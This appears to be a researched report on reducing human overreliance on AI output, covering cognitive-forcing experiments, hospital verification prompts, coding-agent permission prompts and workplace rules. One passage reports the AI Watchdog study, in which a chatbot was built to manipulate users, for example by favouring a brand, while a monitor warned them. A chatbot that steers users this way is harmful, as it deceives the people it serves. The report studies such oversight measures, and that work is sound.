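The half of participants who enjoy thinking more also followed wrong advice more often than the other half. This is partly because the other half made more mistakes of their own (38% against 16% when the advice appeared at once), and picking a wrong ingredient that the AI hadn't suggested did not count as following the AI.

According to the abstract, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The main evidence is that people who trusted and liked the system less did better when it was wrong. This correlation might also run the other way, since catching the AI's mistakes is a good reason to trust it less. On average, participants found the forcing designs significantly more complex (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5), but they did not trust or like them significantly less. Clear dislike appeared only in the high half, so the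 people who seemed to gain most from forcing also liked it least.

### Explanations with a piece missing

A designer can also make people think by leaving out part of the AI's explanation, so they have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) reports two experiments on this. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network whose links had different lengths. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Everyone received a suggested solution with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full one.

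In these tasks, partial explanations left people to work out the rest themselves. They reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. People with a high need for cognition again benefited more from explanations.

This seems to conflict with the experiment on the fictional model Theta, in which explanations made people agree more often with wrong answers. The results may differ because Theta's explanations were harder to check. Someone with the network on the screen can add up the lengths along a suggested path, whereas Theta's readers had to look up facts elsewhere. Vasconcelos and colleagues similarly suggest that some explanations fail to reduce overreliance because they don't make checking easy enough. If a full explanation is easy to check, a designer has little reason to withhold part of it.

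### Questions about the AI's plan

AI tools increasingly write a plan before they produce a long document or program. A flawed plan can lead to a polished draft that does the wrong job. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested whether questions about the plan help people notice. Their 214 participants reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks. GPT-4o had produced these in advance, so everyone saw the same ones. Three of the plans contained a seeded error, meaning a known mistake that the researchers had put there on purpose, and the draft repeated it:

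| Task | Seeded error in the plan |
|---|---|
| Write a library notice (warm-up) | None |
| Analyse reviews of a productivity app | A wrong step |
| Write a persuasive essay on a policy issue | None |
| Reorganise the minutes of a city council | A missing step |
| Summarise a news article | Irrelevant steps |

Participants read the plan and draft and rated how ready they were for use. They then answered the prompt for their group, rated the work again and wrote feedback on it. The researchers compared the feedback with the known errors. There were four groups:

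- No prompt (60 people): they clicked "Proceed".
- Assumptions (45 people): they chose a step of the plan and said what the AI must have assumed, either by picking from a list or in their own words.
- What-if (50 people): they chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- Both prompts, one after the other (59 people).

The assumptions group accepted the fewest faulty drafts and the what-if group accepted the most, and the difference between these two groups was the only significant one in overreliance. According to the abstract, the assumptions prompt "most effectively reduced overreliance", but the assumptions group did not do significantly better than people who had no prompt. The result could therefore mean that the what-if prompt was unhelpful rather than that the assumptions prompt helped.

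Ghosh and colleagues also ran a statistical model that took account of the task, participants' traits and the fact that each person gave several answers. Its results, in Appendix C of the paper, are puzzling:

| Group | Rank in the raw results (1 = most accurate) | Accuracy according to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 1 | 33% |
| Both prompts | 2 | 42% |
| No prompt | 3 | 52% |
| What-if | 4 | 58% |

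The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In the model, the odds of accurate feedback were 0.49 (33 divided by 67) in the assumptions group and 1.08 (52 divided by 48) in the group with no prompt, an odds ratio of about 0.45. Taken literally, this ratio means that the prompt recommended in the abstract made people considerably worse at judging the AI's work.

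However, the model's order is the reverse of the raw order, although the paper calls the two consistent. In the raw results, people were also less accurate on the tasks with seeded errors, but in the model they were more accurate on them. The model also links open-minded thinking to less accurate feedback, the opposite of what one would expect.

The most likely explanation is that the researchers coded the outcome backwards, so that the model predicts mistakes rather than accurate answers. This is an inference, as the paper does not say so. If it is right, the odds ratio for accurate answers is about 2.2 in favour of the assumptions prompt, and the abstract's claim has more support than the raw results suggest. But the appendix also compares the assumptions group directly with the group given no prompt, and that difference is not significant. Until the researchers clarify the coding, the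 0.45 odds ratio is not reliable evidence that the prompt helps or that it harms.

Dropouts may also have skewed the results. The researchers assigned people to the groups in rotation, which should have made the groups almost equal, but fifteen fewer people finished with the assumptions prompt than with no prompt, a difference the researchers attribute to people dropping out. If the least patient people left, those who remained might have caught more errors even without the prompt's help.

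The study therefore moderately supports asking about assumptions rather than asking what-if questions. It does not show that either is better than a "Proceed" button. Participants rated the two prompts together as the most helpful, but the group that saw both did not overrely significantly less than any other group. According to the abstract, people also found the what-if prompt more helpful than the assumptions prompt, but that difference was not significant.

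Interviews with 12 other people suggest how such questions could help. While answering, people often went back to the source documents, even if they had barely looked at them before. One participant had skimmed a draft without knowing where to start checking. When asked about assumptions, this person noticed that the plan relied on information the source did not contain. The question was meant to provoke thought, and it led the participant to check the plan against the source. A designer could prompt this check directly by asking which passage of the source supports a given step.

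### Experiments in which forcing did not help

Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, studied 34 people writing example answers to train a human resources chatbot. Each person completed eight tasks with a reference document and AI-written answers, some of which contained hallucinations. The researchers tried three designs meant to make people think before accepting an AI answer, including one in which people wrote their own answer first. The designs improved the overall quality of the answers but did not significantly reduce the harm from hallucinations. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest benefit.

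Some participants had already written a correct answer and then added the AI's answer to the end of it, even when the two conflicted. A writer can keep both answers and leave the contradiction for the reader, whereas people in the meal experiment had to choose one ingredient, so disagreeing with the AI meant rejecting its advice. Participants who had to write their own answer first also used more of the AI's text on tasks without that requirement, perhaps to make up for the earlier effort.

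*AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment on manipulation rather than hallucination. In it, 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to manipulate them, for example by favouring a brand. A second program monitored the conversation and, in some groups, displayed a warning when it detected an attempt. People without this help went along with the chatbot in 71.7% of their decisions, compared with 53.7% for those who saw the warning. Another group also had to write a reply to the warning, and their decisions did not differ detectably from those of people who had no help.

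The researchers suggest that writing the reply may have used up attention that people needed for reading the chatbot's message, but they did not measure attention. With only 30 people in each group, the study could also have missed a small benefit. People who saw the plain warning followed the chatbot less often than the others, but did not report noticing more manipulation. These results suggest that designers should test a plain warning before adding compulsory work to it.

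### Showing writers how much they have borrowed

Welzel and Vincent (2026) tried a gentler approach in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*. They first asked 47 people to write two pieces about a short story by O. Henry, with or without an AI suggestion, and measured how similar each text was to the suggestion. One measure was word overlap, the number of different words the two texts shared divided by the number of different words in either. It was 0.108 for people who saw a suggestion and 0.093 for those who did not. Overlap rose clearly when the AI gave a complete answer (from 0.104 to 0.128) but not when it gave an outline, although the complete answers and the outlines were for different tasks. Of the 37 people who said they had used the suggestion, only 10 mentioned its wording.

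Welzel and Vincent built a text editor to make this influence visible. Writers paste in any AI output they consult, and bars beside the draft show how closely the draft resembles that output, updating as the person types. The editor prompts reflection but doesn't block anything, so it is not a forcing function in the strict sense. Four students tried it while thinking aloud. One tried to push the bars "down, down", while another concluded from them that they could rely on the AI more.

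Four people are too few to show whether the editor changes how people write, and Welzel and Vincent did not test whether it helps them catch errors. All the suggestions in their main study were accurate. Similarity is also a poor guide to overreliance, because the bars rise when a writer copies a correct sentence and fall when a writer rewords an invented statistic but keeps the error. The editor may suit a teacher who wants students to write in their own words, but a company worried about false claims needs another way to catch them.

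### Distrust and annoyance

An obvious objection is that forcing functions just make people distrust AI, so that they reject good answers along with bad ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues read the meal experiment this way, noting that forcing also reduced reliance on correct advice. The averages allow a rough estimate of this loss. Since the AI was right on three quarters of the questions, people must have removed the right ingredient on about 72% of those when the advice appeared at once, and on about 67% with forcing:

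0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 72 = 56

0.25 × 27 + 0.75 × 67 ≈ 57

So forcing raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about five when it was right. As with hedges, the overall effect depends on the AI's error rate, and here forcing helps only when more than about 21% of the answers are wrong (19 × 0.21 ≈ 5 × 0.79). The simulated AI was wrong 25% of the time, so the two effects almost cancelled out. With an AI that is wrong only 5% of the time, the same effects would lower accuracy by nearly four points. The five-point loss is uncertain, because it comes from rounded averages and could be partly chance, but the objection has some merit for systems that are usually right.

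The two kinds of mistake often differ in how much harm they do. Rejecting a correct suggestion may mean a few minutes of extra work, while accepting a wrong drug dose can injure a patient. If accepting a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the threshold falls from 21% to under 3%, so forcing people to think is worthwhile even with the AI that is wrong 5% of the time. People can also be made to think without becoming more distrustful. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, payment and feedback together led people to reject more of the faulty answers without rejecting more of the correct ones.

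*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) raises a different objection, that existing forcing designs still explain only the AI's recommendation. If the insurance clerk leans towards rejecting a claim and the AI recommends paying it, the clerk sees the reasons for paying but gets no help weighing the reasons against.

Some of Ghosh's interviewees complained about the prompts. One called the assumptions prompt "more annoying than helpful", and another said the what-if prompt interrupted their thinking. But only one of the 12 preferred no prompt overall. They had used the prompts for an hour at most, so their answers are weak evidence of how they would feel after seeing hundreds of them.

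Buçinca and colleagues propose using the most effective designs only in the small share of cases where those designs are likely to improve the decision. This would annoy people less and lead them to reject fewer good answers. But the system would have to predict those cases, partly from its own uncertainty, and language models often give wrong answers high confidence. An employer could instead choose cases by the cost of a mistake, and require the clerk to decide first only on claims above a certain amount.

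## Do pauses keep working in everyday jobs?

In the laboratory experiments, the prompts to think first were new to everyone. At work, the same verification pause may interrupt a person thousands of times and almost always be unnecessary. The best evidence on whether pauses still work under those conditions doesn't involve AI. It comes from hospitals and concerns clinicians who order a drug or test for the wrong patient.

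### Counting wrong-patient orders

A clinician who places orders on a computer can easily put one in the wrong patient's record, often after an interruption. Hospitals used to rely on staff to report these mistakes. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, such reports suggested that an average hospital had about nine a year. Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, found far more by searching the order records for a particular sequence:

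1. A clinician places an order for one patient.
2. The same clinician cancels it within ten minutes.
3. Within the next ten minutes, the same clinician places the order for a different patient.

This is the retract-and-reorder measure. Researchers telephoned clinicians soon after such events and confirmed that 170 of 223 (76%) were wrong-patient orders. Using this measure, Adelman and colleagues estimated that clinicians in four hospitals placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009, or 58 in every 100,000 orders. One clinician in six placed at least one of them.

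*A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) explains that the measure counts near misses, which are errors that somebody caught before they reached the patient. The measure leaves out errors that nobody noticed, which are the most dangerous. Researchers usually assume that both kinds have the same causes, so a design that prevents one will also prevent the other. The count can still mislead if a design changes how often people notice their mistakes. For example, if a new screen layout helps doctors spot a wrong order a minute after placing it, the number of recorded events rises even though patients are safer.

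Prompts to check the patient's identity also address only a small part of the problem, because they don't help with errors such as a wrong dose. In one year of orders at a large health system, Spector and colleagues found 11,537 that fitted the wrong-patient pattern, and another 112,114 that the clinician quickly cancelled and re-entered for the same patient with a different dose, frequency or other detail.

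### A click, a delay and re-typing

Adelman and colleagues then ran a randomised trial with 4,028 clinicians and about 900,000 ordering sessions. One group ordered as usual, and the other two had to confirm who the patient was before they could order anything:

| Prompt | What the clinician had to do | Odds of a retract-and-reorder event, compared with no prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Look at the patient's name, sex and age, and click once | 16% lower (95% confidence interval 2% to 28%) |
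| Re-typing | Type the patient's initials, sex and age | 40% lower (29% to 50%) |

Re-typing worked better, probably because a clinician can click without reading anything but has to find the initials before typing them. But clinicians can still complete the prompt without thinking about which patient they mean. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) describes a similar prompt at another hospital. The patient's details stayed visible at the top of the screen, so clinicians who had opened the wrong record could copy the wrong patient's initials from there.

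Re-typing added 6.6 seconds to each session in the trial. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* reports that at the other hospital it took 6.2 seconds at first and 4.0 seconds for people who knew the system better. They may have become quicker at typing or less careful about checking, but the timings don't show which.

The trial ran from December 2010 to June 2011, too short to show whether the effect would last for years. *Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System* (Green, Hripcsak and colleagues, 2015) reports on a different prompt, followed for two years in five emergency departments. A box appeared for at least 2.5 seconds at the start of each ordering session, for the clinician to confirm the patient's identity. Wrong-patient orders fell by 30% immediately, from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000 orders according to NEJM Journal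 Watch. Two years later they were still 24.8% below the original level, so about five sixths of the effect remained.

This is the strongest sign that a pause can keep working, but the study was not randomised. Green and colleagues compared the departments before and after the change, and used hospital inpatients as a further comparison. Other changes over the two years could have hidden some loss of attention or exaggerated it.

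The pause also took more time than its 2.5-second delay suggests. Clinicians looked at the box for 4.2 seconds on average, which added 2.1 minutes to a shift. Because wrong-patient orders are rare, preventing each one took 1.5 hours of doctors' time. By these figures, the box appeared about 30 times a shift, and a doctor would see it roughly 1,300 times, over some 43 shifts, for each wrong-patient order it prevented. In the same issue of the journal, Robert Wears published an editorial called "'Just a Few Seconds of Your Time…' at Least 130 Million Times a Year". At 4.2 seconds each, 130 million pauses would take about 152,000 hours.

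These errors differ from most AI errors because a doctor who stops for a moment usually knows which patient the order is for. Nobody can tell whether a cited book exists by thinking about it for 2.5 seconds. The hospital evidence therefore applies best to slips in using AI output, such as sending a draft to the wrong client. To catch invented facts, the person has to look them up, and the pause has to be long enough to do so.

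### A photograph instead of a pause

Hospitals have also tried to prevent the same mistake without interrupting staff. In a Boston emergency department, registration staff photographed patients, using cameras and accessories that cost less than $1,600, and the picture appeared in the banner at the top of the record. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* (Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues, 2020) analysed 2.56 million orders placed there over two years and found 133 retract-and-reorder events per 100,000 orders with a photograph on the screen and 186 without one. After adjustment for differences between patients, clinicians and shifts, the odds of such an event were 43% lower with a photograph, a larger reduction than either Adelman's or Green's prompts achieved.

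However, the photographed patients were not chosen at random. Staff photographed fewer of the sickest patients, for example, though this can't explain the result because those patients had fewer wrong-patient orders than others.

Once the hospital began its campaign, the share of orders with a photograph grew by 2.16 percentage points a month. If photographs caused the whole gap of 53 events per 100,000 orders, the department's overall rate should have fallen by about 1.1 events per 100,000 each month (0.0216 × 53), but Salmasian and colleagues report a fall of only 0.19. Unless they gave that figure in the wrong unit, much of the gap probably reflects other differences between the two groups of orders.

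A second study supports the idea but also lacks random assignment. Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, examined 3.4 million ordering sessions at three children's hospitals. The odds of a retract-and-reorder event were 40% lower when the record had a photograph. The overall rate fell from 31.9 events per 100,000 sessions before the hospitals introduced photographs to 24.3 after photographs were in use throughout.

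A photograph may have an advantage over a prompt because people recognise faces quickly, the picture appears where the clinician is already looking, and there is nothing to click away. The nearest equivalent for AI output is a source excerpt beside each claim, but comparing the two takes more effort than recognising a face, so the benefit may well be smaller.

### A strict rule and its workarounds

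A designer who doubts that people will respond to prompts may prefer to make the error impossible. The SAFER Guides, US government guides on the safe use of electronic health records, once recommended something close to this. The 2016 guide on patient identification said that clinicians should be able to open only one patient's record at a time. This seemed sensible because clinicians had told researchers that they switched to another record to deal with an interruption and then sometimes placed the next order there by mistake.

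Adelman later led a randomised trial of this limit, *Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records* (2019). It assigned 3,356 clinicians to a limit of either one open record or four, and covered 12.1 million orders. Clinicians limited to one record had 90.7 wrong-patient sessions per 100,000, compared with 88.0 for those who could open four. The difference was not statistically significant.

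One limitation of the trial is that clinicians allowed to open four records had only one open in 66.2% of their sessions, so the two groups often worked the same way. But in emergency departments they had more than one open in about two thirds of sessions, and the limit made no detectable difference there either (157.8 with the limit and 161.3 without). A modest benefit is still possible, because the results there are compatible with anything from 17% lower odds to 20% higher.

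The limit also made people's work harder, and they found ways around it. Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues (2026), in *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification*, explain that the revised guide dropped the recommendation because of these workarounds as well as the lack of benefit. Clinicians reported using a colleague's log-in to open a second record, or giving orders aloud for somebody else to enter. An order entered under a colleague's name is harder to trace, and a listener may mishear a spoken one. The same revision strengthened the recommendation to display photographs.

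Workarounds can also defeat a check while leaving a record that it took place. Weatherford and colleagues describe staff who are supposed to scan the barcode on a patient's wristband at the bedside but scan a copy elsewhere. The system accepts the scan, although nobody has confirmed which patient is in the bed. Similarly, an office worker who has to open every source before sending a report could open them all and close them unread.

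*Workarounds Emerging From Electronic Health Record System Usage* identifies 15 reasons why clinicians don't use these systems as intended. They include the effort a task takes and social norms, as when staff copy a colleague's workaround or a fellow clinician tells them to use it. A shortcut can therefore spread well beyond the person who found it. Before adding a compulsory step, an employer can watch a few people do the job under time pressure to see what shortcuts they would be tempted to take.

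### Habituation

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to a prompt they see repeatedly, such as a hospital alert, a browser's security warning or a request from a coding tool. Hospital researchers call a similar problem alert fatigue. In *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry*, Garrod, Fox and Rutter (2023) reviewed 15 American studies, some of which included interviews with clinicians. The clinicians blamed alert fatigue on long and indirect alerts, and blamed "clicking fatigue" on the many steps they had to click through. They said slow screens also led to inattentive clicking. The clinicians' own explanations don't show how much attention people lost or how quickly.

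One clinician in the review described relying on the pharmacist to catch mistakes in hurried orders. A second check can therefore weaken the first, because people know somebody else will look.

In Green's emergency departments, doctors saw about 1,300 boxes for each error that the box prevented. "Yes, this is the right patient" was almost always the correct response, so learning to give it quickly reflected accurate experience of the job rather than carelessness. Employers can change that experience by showing the prompt only when an error is reasonably likely, but not by reminding people to pay attention.

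### Permission prompts in coding agents

The closest evidence on AI comes from coding agents, programs that write code and run commands on a user's computer. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can use a verification pause, in which it shows the user a command and runs it only if the user approves.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Anthropic concludes that many users approve commands by reflex.

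The figures are consistent with that but don't prove it. If nearly all the commands are harmless, a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. A plan also gives people more to disagree with, such as its scope or the order of its steps, and rejecting one may be a way of asking for changes. To know whether users are paying attention, researchers need to see how users respond to a command that should be rejected.

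Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for, and nothing dangerous ran if they approved. Only 143 of them (13.6%) rejected the command. About 17% rejected it when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more other requests.

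The fall from 17% to 5% looks like habituation within a single session, though some of it could be because the testers who handled more than 50 requests were the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Habituation within the session is also only part of the problem, since testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early on. They may have brought the habit of approving from their ordinary work, or may not have read the commands even at the start.

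Two further points affect how far to trust the 13.6%. The testers had less reason to be careful than developers on a real project, because a mistake in the test environment could not damage anything of their own. Anthropic also had an interest in showing that people review commands badly, because it published the result while announcing that an automated check would replace most of these requests by default on several of its plans. Still, even if people caught three times as many dangerous commands in their own projects, they would miss more than half.

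Many users had also stopped the requests from appearing. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. These are workarounds too, though Anthropic's software offers them openly, so the 97% leaves out many commands that no one saw.

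Green's prompt lost about a sixth of its effect in two years, while the testers' rate of catching dangerous commands fell by about 70% in one session. Several differences might explain the gap. Green's prompt stayed on the screen for at least 2.5 seconds. It appeared about 30 times a shift, whereas Anthropic says developers may face dozens or hundreds of requests a day. Doctors could answer its question at once, while a developer has to work out what a command will do. A doctor's mistake could also hurt a real patient. The studies measured different outcomes, so they don't show which of these differences matters most.

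### Sign-off rules at Amazon

Requiring a second person's approval also adds a pause. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon planned to do this after a series of outages in its online shop. According to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026), the newspaper had seen internal emails and briefing notes that linked a "trend of incidents" to several causes, including changes that engineers had made with the help of generative AI. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, reportedly wrote that AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers would need sign-off from a more senior engineer.

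Amazon disputed much of this. It told Rogelberg that junior and mid-level engineers do not need such approval, that only one of the incidents involved AI and that none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, according to a company statement quoted by Fortune (2026), an engineer followed "inaccurate advice that an agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Fortune also reports that the Financial Times found that an early version of a document for the meeting named AI-assisted changes as a factor, and that the reference was deleted before the meeting.

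In a public correction, Amazon said the cause of the incident was "unrelated to AI" and blamed a user error that its systems had allowed to spread too far. But an engineer who acts on wrong advice from an AI agent has relied on it too much, even if other things also went wrong. Amazon's point about its systems is still fair, because a change that can affect only a small part of the shop does less harm, whether a person or an AI suggested it.

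Even a senior engineer who reviewed the change could have found nothing wrong with the code, because the mistake was in an old wiki page. To catch it, somebody had to ask where the advice came from and whether the page was still correct. A sign-off rule such as "state the source of the instructions and when it was last updated" would direct the reviewer to the error, while "a senior engineer must approve" on its own relies on the reviewer to think of the question.

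Amazon does confirm other rules. After an earlier interruption at its cloud division, it introduced mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems customers use. This review covers the step at which a mistake takes effect, whether or not anybody used AI. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes further temporary checks on about 335 critical systems. Both rules sensibly concentrate reviewers' time where an error would do the most damage, but neither is evidence that reviewers catch more errors.

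Reviewers can also habituate. If AI tools let junior engineers produce changes faster, the same few senior engineers have more changes to approve, most of which will be fine. A company that adopts such a rule should therefore track how many changes each reviewer sees a day.

### What does each extra error caught cost?

Suppose an employee uses 100 AI outputs a day and 2% of them are wrong. The company adds a ten-second pause before each one, which raises the chance of catching an error by 30 percentage points. The pauses take 1,000 seconds a day, or nearly 17 minutes. With two errors a day, the employee catches an extra 0.6 errors on average, so each extra error caught takes about 28 minutes of pausing.

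In general, if *t* is the length of the pause, *p* the share of the paused outputs that are wrong and *d* the rise in the chance of catching an error, then

time per extra error caught = *t* ÷ (*p* × *d*).

Now suppose that the company can identify the ten riskiest outputs, which contain half of the errors:

| Outputs with a pause | Time per day | Extra errors caught per day | Time per extra error caught |
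|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 16 min 40 s | 0.6 | 28 min |
| The 10 riskiest | 1 min 40 s | 0.3 | Under 6 min |
| The other 90 | 15 min | 0.3 | 50 min |

Pausing only on the riskiest outputs cuts the time spent per caught error to about a fifth, but it also misses half of the errors that pausing on every output would catch. As the last row shows, a company that already pauses on the ten riskiest outputs would spend 50 minutes on each further error it caught by adding the other 90, compared with an average of 28 minutes across all 100. If an hour of the employee's time costs $60, the extra pauses are worthwhile only when an uncaught error costs more than $50.

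The company could also spend the full 1,000 seconds on the ten riskiest outputs, at 100 seconds each. This would catch as many errors as pausing everywhere if the longer check raised detection by 60 points instead of 30. That seems achievable for errors that people can look up, because 100 seconds, unlike ten, is long enough to search for a book title.

The time spent pausing per error caught can rise over time for two reasons. The first is that AI systems improve. If the error rate fell from 2% to 0.2%, pausing on all 100 outputs would take more than four and a half hours for each extra error caught. Green's box took 1.5 hours per event for roughly the same reason. Each pause lasted only 4.2 seconds, but just two orders in a thousand were for the wrong patient.

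Habituation also increases the time spent per catch, by reducing *d*. If the 30-point benefit shrank by a sixth, as in Green's departments, the time per catch would rise from 28 to about 33 minutes. If it shrank by 70%, as the testers' catch rate did in Anthropic's study, each catch would take about an hour and a half. The eventual time per catch could therefore be several times what a company measures in the first week of a new pause.

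### Where to put a pause

A pause is worthwhile when the losses it is likely to prevent outweigh the time it takes. Three features of an output affect this most.

A pause can be worthwhile even when errors are rare if each error could lose a lot of money. Ten seconds of work at $60 an hour costs about 17 cents. If a ten-second pause raises the chance of catching an error by 30 percentage points, it pays for itself on outputs that could lose $50 only if more than about 1.1% of them are wrong. If the possible loss is $5,000, an error rate of about one in 9,000 is enough.

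**Reversibility.** An error that is easy to undo does little harm, even if it looks serious, as long as someone notices it in time. Hospital staff often do. At the health system that Spector and colleagues studied, clinicians cancelled 1.8% of all orders within half an hour, and Garrod and colleagues report that doctors usually spotted their errors when they looked over an order after signing it. This suggests delaying the effect of an action instead of delaying the person. For example, an email program can hold a message for ten minutes while its author gets on with other work. The delay helps if the author remembers that the recipient is wrong, but not if the message contains an invented footnote they have no reason to doubt.

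Pauses should go where errors are common, which requires some way of recognising the outputs likely to contain them. Past mistakes are a better guide than a language model's own confidence, which is unreliable. For example, a company whose staff have found invented citations might add a pause for checking any citation the model completes.

These considerations lead to quite different treatment of different outputs, as in these hypothetical cases:

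| AI output | What happens if it is wrong | Suitable pause |
|---|---|---|
| Notes for the user's own meeting | The user corrects them later | None |
| Routine email to a colleague | A second email usually fixes it | None, or a ten-minute delay before sending |
| Payment to a new supplier | The money may be hard to recover | The user types the account number from the original invoice |
| Report for a client | The client acts on it or publishes it | A named person opens every cited source before delivery |
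| Command that deletes live data | The data may be lost for good | A second engineer checks what the command will delete and whether a backup exists |

The pauses in the table require the user to do something more specific than answer "Are you sure?". Adelman's trial supports this approach, since re-typing the patient's details prevented more errors than clicking to confirm them. The payment example also avoids the weakness of "Are you sure?", because the user has to take the number from the invoice and can't copy it from the screen, which may be wrong.

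Each pause should also be judged by how it affects the user's response to later ones. A needless pause takes ten seconds and reinforces the habit of clicking "Approve". Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Reviewers might do this better if they saw ten requests a week instead of a hundred a day, but Anthropic's experiment did not test that.

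A long pause is therefore easiest to justify for rare, expensive outputs. Deloitte had to deliver its final report to the department only once. Spending two days looking up every reference would have added little to the cost of so large a contract, and nobody does such a check often enough for it to become automatic.

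## Do short, specific rules change behaviour more than long frameworks?

A verification pause can stop someone about to send an AI-written report, but they still have to know what to check. Employers usually cover this in a written policy, often a framework of general principles. The common advice is to replace the framework with a short list of specific rules.

That advice changes three things at once. A rule list is shorter than a framework and more specific, and people can keep it in front of them while they work. A text can have any of these properties without the others, as in these hypothetical examples:

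| Text | Short | Specific | Present when the person acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 30-page AI policy on the company intranet | No | No | No |
| A sign above the desk: "Use AI responsibly" | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Open every cited source before delivery", taught once in a training course | Yes | Yes | No |
| A thick emergency manual, open at the page for the fault | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Open every cited source before delivery", printed above the reference list in the report template | Yes | Yes | Yes |

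Most of the evidence on these properties comes from corporate compliance and medicine, and it is much better for some of them than for others.

### Does a shorter policy work better?

In *Is Less More?*, Köbis, Oded and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of policy length by randomly assigning 1,235 employees of an international technology company to four groups. One group read a 19-page anti-bribery policy in standard legal language, another read a two-page version, a third saw a one-page infographic of the essential rules, and the fourth received no policy. The employees then took a test on the rules, answered questions about how normal they thought bribery was, and played a bribery game in which their choices affected their pay.

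None of the three versions of the policy improved employees' knowledge of the rules or reduced bribery in the game compared with no policy. Results did not differ between the versions either, whether employees read two pages or 19.

The researchers assigned the policies at random, so the result is good evidence about the effect of policy length, but the experiment could easily have missed a difference of a few percentage points. With about 309 people in each group, a comparison of two groups would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 39% in a yes-or-no outcome.

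The test may also have been a poor measure of what people learned from the text. According to Radical Compliance's *Study*, an article for compliance officers, employees read the policy for as long as they wanted and then answered multiple-choice questions. One question was which of four situations did not raise a red flag. A sensible person might get that right without reading any policy, which could explain why the group with no policy did as well as the others. A question about the maximum value of a gift would have been harder to answer by guessing.

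This matters for AI because some of the necessary checks are also hard to guess. Few people would expect a tool to invent page numbers when they only asked it to tidy a reference list. A text warning them about this could teach them something new, whereas most employees already know that bribery is wrong. Bribery is also deliberate, while someone who skips a check is often just saving time.

Employees who believed that bribery was normal were more likely to engage in it, whichever policy they had read. This is a correlation, since the study did not assign beliefs, and people who are willing to pay bribes may tell themselves that everyone does. Köbis, Troost and colleagues (2022), in *Social norms of corruption in the field*, had earlier tried to change perceived norms. They put up posters in a South African town with messages about how common bribery was becoming, and measured perceived norms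 and bribery among 311 people before, during and after. They concluded that such posters can help to reduce bribery, although other events in the town could also have affected a comparison over time.

If the same is true of checking AI output, a rule will do little in an office where managers forward AI summaries they haven't read. Radical Compliance recommends that compliance officers spend less time perfecting the policy and more on whom the company hires, how middle managers talk about conduct and whether the company disciplines people. It also questions the value of any static document, long or short, and recommends an interactive manual that employees can ask about their current situation. Such a manual would change how specific the guidance is and when people see it, but the experiment wasn't designed to vary either.

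### Does specific wording help?

The best-known figures on specific wording come from a Dutch study in which Grol and colleagues compared 12,880 decisions by 61 general practitioners with 47 recommendations from national guidelines. The doctors followed clear recommendations 67% of the time but vague ones just over a third of the time, according to *Developing clinical practice guidelines* (Woolf, Schünemann and colleagues, 2012).

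The gap is large, but the study only observed what doctors did, so the wording may not have caused it. The doctors followed controversial recommendations in 35% of decisions and uncontroversial ones in 68%, almost the same gap. A committee that can't agree on a treatment may well settle on vague wording, and doctors may then ignore the recommendation because they share the committee's doubts, which clearer wording would not remove.

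Shekelle and colleagues avoided this problem with a randomised experiment. They gave doctors either specific or non-specific guidelines on when to order a test, then asked what they would do for patients described in short written cases. Doctors with the specific guidelines said they would order more tests for patients who needed them and fewer for patients who did not, as summarised in *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* (Oxman, Schünemann and Fretheim, 2006).

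A designer of AI rules should aim for improvement in both directions, as in this experiment, not just more caution. But the patients were hypothetical, and the doctors had just read the guideline and had no other patients waiting to distract them. Oxman and colleagues found no other experiment of this kind when they searched in 2006.

According to Woolf and colleagues, the psychologists Michie and Johnston drew on psychological research to argue that rewriting guidelines in behaviourally specific terms is the most cost-effective way to get people to follow them. When a rule is vague, readers have to decide whether it applies to their case and then work out what to do. A consultant with a deadline who is told to "review AI output appropriately" has to do both. Editing a sentence also costs far less than retraining a workforce, so it could be worthwhile even if the effect is modest.

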